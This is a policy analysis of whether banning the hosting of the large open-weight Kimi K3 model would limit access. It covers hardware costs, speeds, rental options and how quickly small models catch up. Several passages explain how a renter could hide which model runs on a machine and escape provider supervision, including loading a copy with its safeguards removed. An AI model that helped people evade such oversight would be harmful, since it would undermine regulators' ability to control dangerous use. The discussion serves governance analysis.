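At 3.6 tokens per second, K3 would write 311,000 tokens a day, or well over 200,000 English words, which is far more than one person can read. It would still be painfully slow to work with, because a 2,000-token answer takes over nine minutes and K3 writes out its reasoning before every answer. A typical coding-agent session that SemiAnalysis recorded for its tests had 65 turns with 444 tokens of output each, which would take more than two hours at this speed even if reading the input took no time.

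Real machines run slower than the limit, sometimes much slower. Eight of the newest Nvidia chips can together read about 64 TB per second, which should allow 470 tokens per second. vLLM's developers measured 111 for a single user, then tripled this to 331 with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and K3 checks them all in one pass. When several drafted tokens are right, the machine produces them in little more time than it would need for one. K3 typically accepted 4.7 tokens per pass on code and 2.6 on creative writing.

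The 16 H200s have more total bandwidth than eight B300s, but the user who ran K3 on them got only 16.8 tokens per second. The user blamed the slow speed on converting the weights, which is necessary because the H200 can't calculate directly with 4-bit numbers. A machine can easily be much slower than its bandwidth allows, so the formula is most useful for ruling machines out.

### The cheapest runs on record

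The best documented way to run these models without a data centre is to connect several Mac Studios. A Mac Studio's processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory, which in the M3 Ultra version can deliver 819 GB per second.

Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested a stack of Mac Studios that cost just under $40,000, and admitted being unable to justify spending that much. Apple had lent Geerling the machines to show off a new feature that lets connected Macs read each other's memory with very little delay. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that, on a similarly priced cluster, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 ran at 25 tokens per second with the feature and five without it.

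MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes a later test on a larger setup, by the hobbyist Alex Ziskind. He ran a copy of K3 compressed to 817 GB on four Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each, at around $16,000 apiece. The cluster read prompts at 238 tokens per second and wrote at 14.7. At those speeds, the Chicago programmer's request from the first section, with 20,000 tokens in and 2,000 out, would take about three minutes and 40 seconds. Building a web application took the cluster four hours and a cloud service about 15 minutes. A four-hour wait is a real disadvantage, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware, because the cloud service used different models. MindStudio also sells access to cloud models, so it has an interest in the result.

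A gaming PC can just about run a trillion-parameter model. Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking* reports one to two tokens per second for a version compressed to under 2 bits per parameter, on a PC with a 24 GB graphics card and 256 GB of RAM. With less RAM, the PC has to read from disk and drops below one token per second. Even the smallest copy of K3 would have to run from disk on a PC with 256 GB of RAM.

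Memory prices rose in 2026 as data centres competed for supply. This considerably raises the price of the cheaper machines, because memory makes up much of it. Geerling's stack cost about $27 per gigabyte of memory and Ziskind's about $31, but the difference is only a rough sign of the increase because the stacks may have differed in other ways. Apple has also discontinued the model Ziskind bought.

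### Five kinds of machine

The table below summarizes these results. Only the Mac price comes from a documented purchase. The other prices are rough estimates, partly because sellers of large AI machines tend to quote privately. The power figures are also rough estimates. The server's speed is the limit calculated above. The other speeds were measured, except for K3's speed on the gaming PC.

| Machine | Price | Power | What it can run | Tokens per second, one user | Tokens per day, one user |
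|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC, 24 GB graphics card and 256 GB memory | $5,000 or more | 0.6 kW | Kimi K2 Thinking at under 2 bits; K3 only from disk | 1–2; K3 under 1 | 86,000–173,000; K3 fewer |
| Four Mac Studios, 2 TB memory | $64,000 | Under 2 kW | K3 compressed to 817 GB | 14.7 | 1.3 million |
| Server with 1.6 TB or more of ordinary memory | Tens of thousands of dollars | 1 kW | K3 in full | At most 3.6 at 500 GB/s | 311,000 |
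| Eight B300-class accelerators | $500,000 | 14 kW | K3 in full, for many users | 111, or 331 with speculative decoding | 9.6 or 29 million |
| Rack of 72 GB300 accelerators | $4 million | 130 kW or more | K3 in full, for very many users | 118 or 370, using 16 of the chips | 10 or 32 million |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3, should need much the same hardware.

A rack costs about 60 times as much as the Macs. For a single user, it is only eight times as fast, or 25 times with speculative decoding, but people buy racks to serve multiple users.

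### Why sharing a machine makes tokens cheap

If only one person is using K3, the machine reads 137 GB of weights for each token but does little arithmetic with them, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. If many people are waiting for their next token, the machine can batch their requests, reading each weight once and using it for all of them.

Serving many users at once saves less with K3 than it would if every token used the same weights, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If 256 people are waiting at once and the router spreads their tokens evenly, almost every expert in every layer gets at least one token, and the machine has to read the entire 1.56 TB of weights. Eight B300s can do that in about 24 milliseconds, or 41 times per second. Each person then gets 41 tokens per second, and the machine produces about 10,500 in total, which is 22 times the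 limit of 470 for one person, for the same price. These figures are upper limits, since the machine also has to read everybody's context and do the arithmetic.

In the H200 report, one request for 512 tokens took 28 seconds when the machine had nothing else to do. With 54 requests at once, the typical wait about doubled, to 60 seconds, but total output rose nearly ninefold, from 16.8 to 147 tokens per second. Output was still rising at 54 requests, the most the user tried.

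Newer chips generate far more tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens per second. Eight chips would therefore produce about 4.2 billion tokens a day. SemiAnalysis puts the cost at 10 to 14 cents per million tokens, based on what data-centre operators charge for these chips. Faster service costs more because fewer people can share the machine. At 200 tokens per second per user, the lowest cost rises from 10 cents to 31 cents per million tokens.

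SemiAnalysis counts input and output tokens together, so these costs are not directly comparable to Moonshot's much higher price of $15 per million output tokens. It replayed recordings of coding agents, in which a typical turn had 142,000 tokens of input. Most of that input repeats earlier turns, and a machine that still has the results from those turns in memory can skip nearly all the work of processing it.

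Memory for context also limits how many people can share a machine. SemiAnalysis's architecture study *Kimi K3* found that eight B300s have room for 3.25 million tokens of context after loading the weights, enough for about 160 requests of the programmer's size. With the long agent sessions, however, the machine ran short of memory when more than eight were active at once. It began discarding stored results that it soon needed again and had to recompute.

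### Why Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators

Moonshot's launch post recommends at least 64 accelerators, though the model needs only eight to load. The recommendation is meant to improve efficiency and isn't a minimum. Moonshot explains that "inference efficiency likewise benefits from larger high-bandwidth communication domains", meaning bigger groups of chips with very fast links between them.

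If an operator spreads the experts over eight chips, each chip holds 112 experts per layer, which take up 181 GB of its memory. Over 64 chips, each holds 14 per layer, which take up 23 GB. The freed memory can hold context for more users, and with more users, each expert processes more tokens every time the chip reads it. Spreading the experts out also creates a lot of traffic between chips, because in every layer tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts and the results have to come back. Ordinary network cables would slow this down badly, so the chips need fast links.

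Linking more chips together moderately raises the measured throughput of each one. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports 8,047 tokens per second per chip for a rack of 72 linked GB300s, about a third more than for B300s in machines of eight. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* reports only 4,579 per chip for a rack of the older GB200s, which is less than for the B300s, so a newer chip can matter more than a bigger group.

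An extra third is worth a lot to a company that sells billions of tokens a day, but a university or criminal gang that wants K3 for its own use can do without it. The relevant barrier for a hosting ban is therefore the cost of an eight-chip machine, about $500,000. Using Moonshot's figure of 64 chips would overestimate that barrier several times over.

### When owning beats paying a host

Whether owning a machine makes sense depends mostly on how busy the owner can keep it. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for new input but 30 cents for input it has recently processed and still has stored. It says that over 90 per cent of the input in coding work qualifies for the lower price. At 90 per cent, one of SemiAnalysis' typical turns would cost about nine cents at Moonshot's prices, or roughly 61 cents per million tokens of input and output combined.

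This is directly comparable to the 10 to 14 cents that SemiAnalysis calculates for a busy machine. A host charges about four to six times the cost of the chips alone. Part of the difference covers staff and chips that sit idle at night, and larger hosts may also owe Moonshot money under the licence.

Renting eight B300s costs $434 to $576 a day at the rates SemiAnalysis uses, or about $160,000 to $210,000 a year. Buying them should cost a similar amount. An owner who paid $500,000, used the machine for four years and paid 12 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity would spend about $140,000 a year, excluding space and cooling. To beat Moonshot's prices, the owner would have to run around 5,000 to 6,600 agent turns a day, or 75 to 100 typical coding sessions. That would use only about a fifth of the machine's capacity.

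A company with a few hundred programmers could easily generate that much work. It would also have to pay at least one engineer to maintain the machine, which might double the number of sessions it needs. Even so, self-hosting K3 is a normal business decision for a company this size, and some would save money.

Buying the hardware makes no financial sense for one person. Running day and night, the Mac cluster could answer about 390 requests a day like the Chicago programmer's. A host would charge $35 for them, so the cluster would take five years at that rate to recover its $64,000 cost, not counting electricity. A programmer who made 50 such requests a day would need 39 years, and would get slower answers from a compressed copy of the model. Individuals who buy these machines do it for privacy, independence or fun.

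### Who can afford which machine

Millions of people own a gaming PC or could buy one. These PCs can run much smaller models comfortably, and those models keep getting better, but they are close to useless for running K3. Access, as defined here, requires a worthwhile speed and quality. Almost none of these people would have that kind of access to K3 without a host, so the first premise is true for them.

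The Macs cost about as much as an expensive car, which some enthusiasts, consultants and small laboratories can afford. Using the smallest copy of K3 would lower the price to perhaps $20,000. Neither the Macs nor a server with a lot of ordinary memory needs a special electricity supply. Both are good enough for somebody who can leave a question running over lunch, but not for a business with customers waiting.

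The slow machines are least useful to the commercial users whom some governments want to move off Chinese models. They are more useful to a patient person with a few dangerous questions, such as how to make a virus, who can wait for an answer. At 14.7 tokens per second, the Macs generate 1.3 million tokens a day. The answers would still have to be accurate, and nobody seems to have shown how much accuracy a heavily compressed K3 would lose on such questions. If the danger comes from agents that have to try thousands of things, as in a hacking campaign, speed matters much more and the Macs would be a serious handicap.

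At half a million dollars, an eight-accelerator machine is too expensive for nearly all individuals, but it is an ordinary equipment purchase for a large company, a research university or a government agency. A successful ransomware gang could afford one too. The machine draws about as much power as several electric ovens and produces a lot of noise and heat, so it needs a server room and someone who knows how to run it. Few organisations own one today, partly because hosts sell access to the same models so cheaply. If a ban removed the hosts, more organisations would have a reason to buy one.

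Racks belong to cloud companies, AI laboratories and a few very large firms. These owners can serve K3 to the public at the lowest prices, and they would also be the easiest for a regulator to find.

Users can also share the price of a machine, because one eight-chip machine can serve many people. A hundred people could each contribute $5,000 to buy one and get much better service than a $5,000 computer would give them. Under a hosting ban, they would first have to find a lawful way to count as one organisation.

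## How long the hardware barrier lasts

A hosting ban on Kimi K3 works only as long as people need a host to get what K3 offers. They could stop needing one if K3 becomes cheap to run, which will probably take years, or if somebody releases a much smaller model that is just as good. Much smaller models have matched earlier large ones within months, at least on benchmarks. Such a release is the main threat to the argument's second premise, that the abilities that matter stay in very large models.

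### When K3 itself becomes cheap to run

Compression can shrink K3 only so far, so the cost of running it depends mostly on the price of memory. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) puts four of Apple's newest Mac Studios, with 256 GB each, at a total of roughly $38,000, or about $37 per gigabyte including the rest of the computer. The two older Mac clusters described above cost about $27 and $31 per gigabyte, so the price has risen.

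At $37 per gigabyte, the 1.68 TB of memory that K3 needs in full costs about $62,000, and the 610 GB for its roughest copy costs about $23,000. Somebody with $30,000 can therefore already run K3 badly. For K3 to run on a $3,000 machine, the price of memory would have to fall below $5 per gigabyte for the rough copy and $2 for the full one. If memory prices halved every three years, the rough copy would reach $3,000 in about nine years and the full one in about 13. That rate is only an assumption, and prices rose in 2026.

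A cheaper approach is to use less memory and leave most of the weights on a disk. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an experimental program that slowly runs a 1.5 TB model with only 25 GB of RAM. K3 uses 137 GB of weights per token, so a drive that reads 10 GB per second would take 14 seconds per token if nothing stayed in memory. At that speed, a 2,000-token answer would take more than seven hours.

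The same idea works much better with smaller models. In *AI On Your Gaming PC* (2026), Hackaday tried Strata, a program that keeps the most frequently used experts of a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model on the graphics card and the full set in ordinary memory. Strata's developer reports 50 to 90 tokens per second on a gaming card with 12 GB of memory, in a PC with at least 32 GB of RAM. That is fast enough for comfortable use, though the model is far weaker than K3.

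### How quickly small models match big ones

In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI measured how long it took for a model that fits on one gaming graphics card to match the best model in the world. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and then cost under $2,500. Epoch AI assumed 4-bit weights and a context of 8,000 tokens, and required everything to fit in the card's own memory. This limited models to about 40 billion parameters, or 28 billion for the period when the older RTX 4090 was the best card available.

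The study plotted the scores of the best small models against their release dates, did the same for the best models of any size, and fitted a straight line to each set of scores. The lag is the average distance between the two lines, in months.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
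| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. In July 2025 a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG scored 74 per cent.

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits this, since it's harder to prepare a model for whatever users ask than for a fixed set of questions. The other three measures also overlap, because the Intelligence Index included both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

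The study's assumption about context was also generous. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens per answer, which raises the memory needed for context from 6.6 to about 15 GiB. By the study's formula, the RTX 5090 then has room for only about 25 billion parameters. But the study excluded setups like Strata's, which also use ordinary memory, and including them would have shortened the lag a little.

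### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI does not seem to have repeated this study, but later figures allow a rough update. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* summarises an April 2026 report by Artificial Analysis. In that report, two small models, Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters and Gemma 4 with 31 billion, scored comparably to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

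The lag is longer on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model released in February 2026 scores 144.9. That falls between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of February 2025, at 142.0, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at 147.3. The small Qwen model was therefore about ten to twelve months behind the leading models, although the margins of error are several points wide.

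The same table gives an idea of how long the hardware barrier lasted for Kimi K2 Thinking, one of Moonshot's earlier models. It came out in November 2025 with a trillion parameters and scores 145.6. Less than four months later, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen came within a point of that score. If a government had banned hosting K2 Thinking on the day of its release, people with a good gaming PC would have had a model with nearly the same benchmark results by the end of February.

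K3.1 Pro has a bigger lead, scoring 46 on the current version of the Intelligence Index while the next open-weight model scores 33, according to Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*. On 4 December 2026 Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and runs in 18 GB of memory. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports that it scores 25, the highest of any model under 150 billion parameters. That is one point below Mistral Large 4, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, but 21 below K3.1 Pro.

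Small models seem to fall further behind as the tests get harder. On an earlier, easier version of the index, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen scored 46 in the spring of 2026, about four-fifths of the 57 that K3 scored that summer. On the current version, Qwen4-35B scores only a little over half as much as K3.1 Pro. A government worried about difficult, multi-step tasks could therefore expect the barrier to last longer than the four months it lasted for K2 Thinking.

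### The months before the weights come out

The lags above start from the release of a closed model. A hosting ban has no effect on an open model until its weights are public, usually some months after the closed model's release, so those months have to be subtracted from the lags.

Epoch AI estimated this part of the lag for January to May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model must have the higher score. It had averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Separately, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched the score of a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

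In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think different periods need different tests. They divided the history of language models into three eras, chose four benchmarks for each, and measured how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. That time roughly halved from one era to the next. In the reasoning era, which began with o1, open models took 8.5 months. In the agent era, they took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the researchers' tests, but they prefer Fable for their daily work.

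Results from private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, help explain their preference. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks put open models eight to ten months behind on the private ones and four to six months behind on the public ones, probably because developers train their models towards public tests. Hosting may also account for part of the gap. People who run private tests often use outside providers to keep Moonshot or Alibaba from seeing the questions, and some providers run the models with subtle faults.

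On the stricter rule, the best open models were about six months behind in early 2026, while models for a gaming PC were ten to twelve months behind. The difference is four to six months, close to the gap for K2 Thinking. A hosting ban would have limited access to an ability only during those months, when an open model had it but most people needed a host to use it.

### What lowers the barrier

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open-weight model that would run on Apple's most expensive laptop. The laptop had 128 GB of memory throughout, but between May 2024 and May 2026 the best model's score on the Intelligence Index rose from 10 to 47. The article attributes this to three changes in the models:

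- Mixture-of-experts models began to use only a few billion parameters per token, so a laptop could run a 117-billion-parameter model at 40 to 60 tokens per second.
- Better quantisation stored the experts in about 2 bits and the more sensitive parts in 8, which shrank a model of 284 billion parameters to 81 GB.
- Developers got much better at training small models to reason. One with 27 billion parameters came within a point of the 284-billion-parameter model.

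The scores are for uncompressed models, and the article estimates that a typical 4-bit copy loses one to three points. Writing also slows by 30 to 50 per cent once the context passes about 10,000 tokens. Even so, the rise is very large for a machine that barely changed.

Distillation also helps small models catch up, and publishing K3 makes it easier. A company with one eight-accelerator machine can use K3 to generate training examples continuously, then release a small model trained on them. A hosting ban would not prevent this, because the company runs K3 only for itself. The public weights would remain one of the best tools for building small models that could replace K3.

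Desktop computers are also improving, and some developers now design models for them. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them per token. It runs on two of the new Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). These machines can read memory at 1.2 TB per second, about 50% faster than the previous generation. In Meta's benchmarks, the model outperformed K3 on agentic tasks and visual reasoning, Engadget reported.

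If those benchmarks are a fair guide, the hardware needed to run a model as capable as K3 went from a $500,000 server to $38,000 worth of desktop computers within three months of the release of K3's weights. But Meta chose the benchmarks and has an interest in the result, so it's safer to say only that Muse Spark Open is in the same class as K3.

### What raises it

The largest open models keep growing. Kimi K2, which Willison described in July 2025 as one of the largest, has a trillion parameters. K3, a year later, has 2.8 trillion, so it needs 2.8 times as much memory at the same number of bits per parameter.

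This growth makes it more expensive to keep up with the best open model, but not to run a model with K2's abilities. The hardware barrier therefore lasts much longer for a company that competes with users of the newest model than for a criminal who needs help with one task. The criminal only has to wait until a small model can do that task, however large the newest model is by then.

Users also want more from a model than they did in 2025. Epoch AI found that the average length of answers was growing fivefold a year for reasoning models and 2.2-fold for other models. Longer answers take more memory and more time. People increasingly run several agents at once, and each agent needs memory for its own context. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) describes running about 15 agents, all using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen, on eight gaming cards from 2020, which works out to about two agents per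 card. A host can run thousands, so even a gaming PC that matched K3 on a single question could not replace a host for a job that needs many agents at once.

Scarce hardware also tends to prolong the barrier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. As long as that continues, data centres will compete with everyone else for memory and chips. The shortage raises hosts' costs too, but they can spread them over many customers.

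### A worked estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in early November 2026, needs an eight-accelerator server to run in full at a useful speed. How long until an equally capable model can run on hardware costing $30,000 or $3,000?

At current Mac prices, $30,000 buys about 800 GB of memory. For $3,000, someone can buy a gaming PC. If its graphics card has 32 GB of memory, the card might hold 40 billion parameters. A setup like Strata's might handle a little over 100 billion.

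If K3.1 Pro follows the pattern of earlier models on public benchmarks, the delay will be about three months for $30,000 of hardware and four to six months for $3,000. Muse Spark Open reached K3's class on slightly more than $30,000 of hardware in under three months, and the gap between large and small open models was four to six months.

Another way to estimate how long the barrier lasts is to use the densing law, which Osman cites from *Nature Machine Intelligence*. A study of 51 open models on five benchmarks found that the number of parameters needed for a given performance halved about every three and a half months. At that rate, getting from 2.8 trillion to 40 billion parameters would take about six halvings, or 21 months. Halving the memory K3.1 Pro needs would take about four months and bring it roughly within the $30,000 budget.

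Under the densing law, a small model should have taken 17 months to match K2 Thinking, but Qwen nearly did so in under four. Small models have been improving faster than the law predicts, their benchmark scores overstate their ability, or, probably, both. The law is also based on tests of models not yet trained to reason or work as agents, so it's an unreliable guide to K3.1 Pro.

Osman expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, to fit on one 32 GB gaming card within about 18 months, by late 2027, and he calls this forecast conservative. K3.1 Pro is more capable than GLM-5.2, so by the same reasoning a model that matches it should take longer to fit on such a card. Osman's company helps people run models on their own hardware, which may make him optimistic.

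For difficult practical work, a reasonable estimate is that the barrier lasts 12 to 24 months with $3,000 of hardware. The lower end allows for benchmark scores that overstate the ability of small models, and the upper end is a little longer than the densing law predicts. With $30,000 of hardware, doubling or quadrupling the three-month benchmark estimate gives six to 12 months. Doubling seems like the minimum adjustment, because the measured lag of open models roughly doubled in private tests.

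The table gives the delay from the release of K3.1 Pro's weights. The first two rows assume that memory prices halve every three years and that K3.1 Pro can be compressed as far as K3.

| What must run without a host | On $30,000 | On $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro itself, as a rough copy | Already possible | About 9 years |
| K3.1 Pro itself, at full quality | About 3 years | About 13 years |
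| A model with similar public benchmark scores | About 3 months | 4–6 months |
| A model as good by the densing law | About 4 months | About 21 months |
| A model as good at difficult practical work | 6–12 months | 12–24 months |

These figures are the longest delays a hosting ban could cause, because they are measured from the release of the weights. If a ban took effect six months after release, each delay would be six months shorter. If public benchmarks are the right measure, that ban would come too late to delay anything.

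The first two rows matter only to a government that objects to K3.1 Pro specifically, for example because it suspects a hidden backdoor. A government that is worried about the model's abilities should look at the last three rows, because a different model with the same abilities is just as dangerous.

If the aim is to keep businesses off the best Chinese models, the ban could work for longer. Each new generation would need expensive hardware, so a company without that hardware would always be limited to Chinese models some months behind the best. The ban would have to cover every new generation, and it would fail if companies were satisfied with the smaller models.

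All these estimates also assume that developers will keep publishing small models. They have so far, and Alibaba's first open model in the Qwen4 series was the 35-billion-parameter version, ahead of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max. If other companies follow the same order, the version that runs at home could be public before there is any large open model whose hosting could be banned.

### Why a fixed size threshold would age badly

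A law could define the models it covers by size, say a trillion parameters or more. Size is easy to check, but the size needed for a given ability falls quickly. In 2022 the smallest model to score above 60 per cent on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had 540 billion parameters. Scientific American reports that by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion had done it.

A trillion-parameter threshold would already give odd results. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis.

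| Open-weight model | Parameters | Intelligence Index | Covered by a threshold of 1 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 46 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 33 | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 32 | No |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 31 | No |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 30 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | 26 | Yes |

The threshold would cover Mistral Large 4 and exempt three models that score higher. Developers could also aim for 990 billion parameters to stay under it, as companies sometimes keep their number of employees just below the level at which a regulation applies.

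Legislators could lower the threshold every year, or replace it with a test of what each model can do. Either change would extend the law to the better small models but do little to stop people from using them. After providers stopped serving a dangerous model of 35 billion parameters, anyone with a gaming PC could still download and run it.

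## Renting computing power to run the model oneself

The third premise of the case for a hosting ban is that people without the hardware depend on businesses that have it. Some of these businesses rent out accelerators by the hour, and a customer can use these to run Kimi K3 privately. A ban on serving would not apply, because only the customer's own organisation gets answers from the model.

### What it costs to rent a machine for K3

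Runpod, a company that rents out computing power, publishes instructions for running K3 on eight B300s, the smallest Nvidia machine that holds the full model. Eight of AMD's MI355X accelerators also work, according to vLLM. The customer chooses the machine, enters the name of a ready-made software package for K3 and attaches 1.8 TB of storage. Downloading the weights usually takes about half an hour, and loading them into the accelerators usually takes about another half hour. Runpod charges $71.92 an hour, billed by the second, plus about $100 a month for the storage.

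K3 also runs on older chips. Hyperstack, another rental company, ran it on 32 H100s, which together cost $64 an hour. Eleven minutes after the software started, the model was answering questions with its full context of a million tokens.

| Machine | One hour | One day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B300s from Runpod | $71.92 | $1,726 | $51,782 |
| 32 H100s from Hyperstack | $64 | $1,536 | $46,080 |
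| Eight B300s at the rates SemiAnalysis uses | $18–24 | $434–576 | $13,000–17,300 |

Runpod charges three to four times the rate that SemiAnalysis uses, probably because its customers can leave at any time and it has to cover the cost of hours when a machine is not rented.

Someone who wants K3 for an evening would pay about $288 for an hour of setup and three hours of use, plus storage. The machine would generate 1.2 million tokens in those three hours at 111 tokens per second, the speed vLLM's developers measured for one user. The $64,000 cluster of Macs would take almost a full day to generate that much, and it runs a compressed copy of the model.

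Buying a similar machine costs about $500,000, which would pay for 290 days of continuous rental from Runpod. Over four years, owning one costs roughly $140,000 a year, enough to rent one for 1,950 hours a year. Renting is cheaper for anyone who needs the machine for less than about five hours a day on average. A company that uses K3 only during office hours would pay about the same either way, but renting avoids the large upfront payment and the need for a server room.

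Paying a host is usually much cheaper than either. At Moonshot's launch prices, the cost of renting Runpod's machine for an hour would buy about 800 requests like the Chicago programmer's. A customer doing typical coding-agent work would have to run nearly 20,000 turns a day on that machine to bring the cost per turn down to Moonshot's. That is about two-thirds of what SemiAnalysis's measurements suggest the machine can handle. Runpod also sells access to K3 through an API, and recommends that option for most steady, moderate workloads. If a hosting ban removed the API, many customers with such workloads would have a reason to rent.

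They could also share the cost. Runpod's suggested settings let the machine handle 16 requests at once, each with up to 128,000 tokens of context, so 16 colleagues would pay about $4.50 an hour each. Someone willing to accept a lower-quality copy could spend less. Unsloth's smallest version of K3 needs about 610 GB of memory, and eight H100s have 640 GB in total. Renting them at Hyperstack's hourly rate of $2 per chip would cost $16 an hour.

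### What a ban on finished services would miss

A ban on serving would force Runpod to close its K3 API, but Runpod could keep renting machines to people who load K3 themselves. A software company with a few engineers could switch from the API to a rented machine in a day.

Most users would not rent computing power to run K3 themselves. A Runpod customer has to set up storage, start a server from a command line and wait half an hour while the machine appears frozen. An AI coding assistant could do much of this, but people who use K3 through a chat app would probably choose another model instead. The ban would therefore still considerably reduce the number of people using K3. It would have the least effect on people who particularly want K3 and are prepared to spend a few hundred dollars.

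Those people would also escape an inference provider's supervision. According to Runpod's own comparison, a customer with a rented machine has no rate limits, controls all the software and can fine-tune the model. That customer could also load a version of K3 whose safeguards somebody else has removed. If the ban is meant to stop dangerous users, it could make matters worse by pushing them from a supervised API to a private machine.

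A provider barred from selling a model's answers could also blur the difference between renting and serving. It could add a button that rents a machine, loads K3 and gives the customer a private web address. The customer would technically be running the model, but the provider would have set everything up. Legislators could count renting out a machine with the model already loaded as serving. The provider could then replace the button with a page of instructions. Runpod, Hyperstack and Lambda already publish such guides, and a law against instructions would be much harder to defend.

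### Extending the ban to rented machines

A stricter law could forbid rental companies to let their customers run K3. A company that owned its machine could then run K3 for its staff, while one that rented an identical machine could not. Startups would suffer most, since they are less likely to have $500,000 to spend on hardware. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a four-year lease counts as renting. They could treat owners and renters alike by forbidding owners to run K3 as well, but that would ban private use.

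The stricter law is hard to enforce because a rental company doesn't normally know which model a customer is running. It knows the customer's account details and payment method, how many chips they rent and for how long, and how much data goes in and out. It needs most of this information for billing.

Customers who follow Runpod's guide leave strong clues. The software package has "kimi-k3" in its name, and the machine downloads 1.56 TB from Hugging Face in 96 files. But a customer who wanted to hide the model could rename the package and copy the weights from private storage over an encrypted connection. The rental company would then see a large transfer followed by eight busy accelerators. Many legal uses look the same, including running another model of similar size.

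The company could look further, since it controls the building and usually the software underneath the customer's. It could search the customer's storage for files that match K3's, or inspect the machine's memory. Either search might also expose medical records, source code or an unreleased product. The company would have to search innocent customers too, because their accounts look the same from outside. In *Beyond Training*, a study of ways to govern AI models while they are running, Ansari (2026) notes that monitoring computing power already faces privacy obstacles. These obstacles are greater for inference, because individual queries reveal more about a person than a training run does.

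Customers can also buy protection against inspection. Some accelerators, including the H100 and B200, support confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip is working on it so that even the machine's owner can't read it by searching the memory.

The same technology could help a regulator, because the hardware can issue a signed statement about the software it is running. A law could require everyone who rents a large machine to produce a statement naming an approved model. Ansari thinks such statements could be ready for use in inference within two or three years. But such a law would turn a ban on a few listed models into a permit system, and a university that had just trained its own model would need approval before renting a machine to run it.

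### Proposals to check customers

Researchers who study cloud companies as a point of control have mostly proposed checking customers rather than searching machines. According to Ansari's summary, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that companies selling computing power could help regulators by securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing and enforcing rules. Egan and Heim had separately proposed "know your customer" checks, modelled on those banks use against money laundering.

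Those checks suited frontier training runs, which are so large and slow that a cloud company has few such customers and plenty of time to identify them. A training run takes millions of GPU-hours, while running K3 on eight chips for four hours takes 32. If companies had to report every workload as small as that, the reports would cover a huge number of ordinary businesses and researchers, and officials would struggle to find the few worth investigating.

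Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, proposed monitoring the computing used for inference as well, on the grounds that developers were relying less on ever larger training runs to improve their models. Ansari's study, published in September 2026, goes into much more detail. It rates twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale:

- "Deployable" means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.
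- "Near-term" means that the technology exists but needs two or three years of further work.
- "Requires R&D" means that important parts are missing and may take five to ten years.
- "Speculative" means that nobody has a version in commercial use.

Fifteen of the twenty items on the list are rated deployable, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which sell access to models they run themselves. The last column of the table below applies the same list to companies that rent out machines and leave the software to the customer.

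| Mechanism | Ansari's verdict | Could a company that only rents out the machine use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the tokens in each request | Deployable | No |
| Logging which experts a request uses | Near-term | No |
| Counting cached and reasoning tokens | Deployable | No |
| Tracking which region serves a request | Deployable | Yes, it knows where the machine is |
| Identifying accounts and tracing requests | Deployable | Accounts only |
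| Measuring power and cost per request | Speculative | Only for the machine as a whole |
| Signed statements from secure hardware | Near-term | If the customer cooperates |
| Mathematical proof of which model gave an answer | Requires R&D | If the customer cooperates |
| A hardware certificate for each answer | Requires R&D | If the customer cooperates |
| Signing agents' actions and records | Deployable | No |
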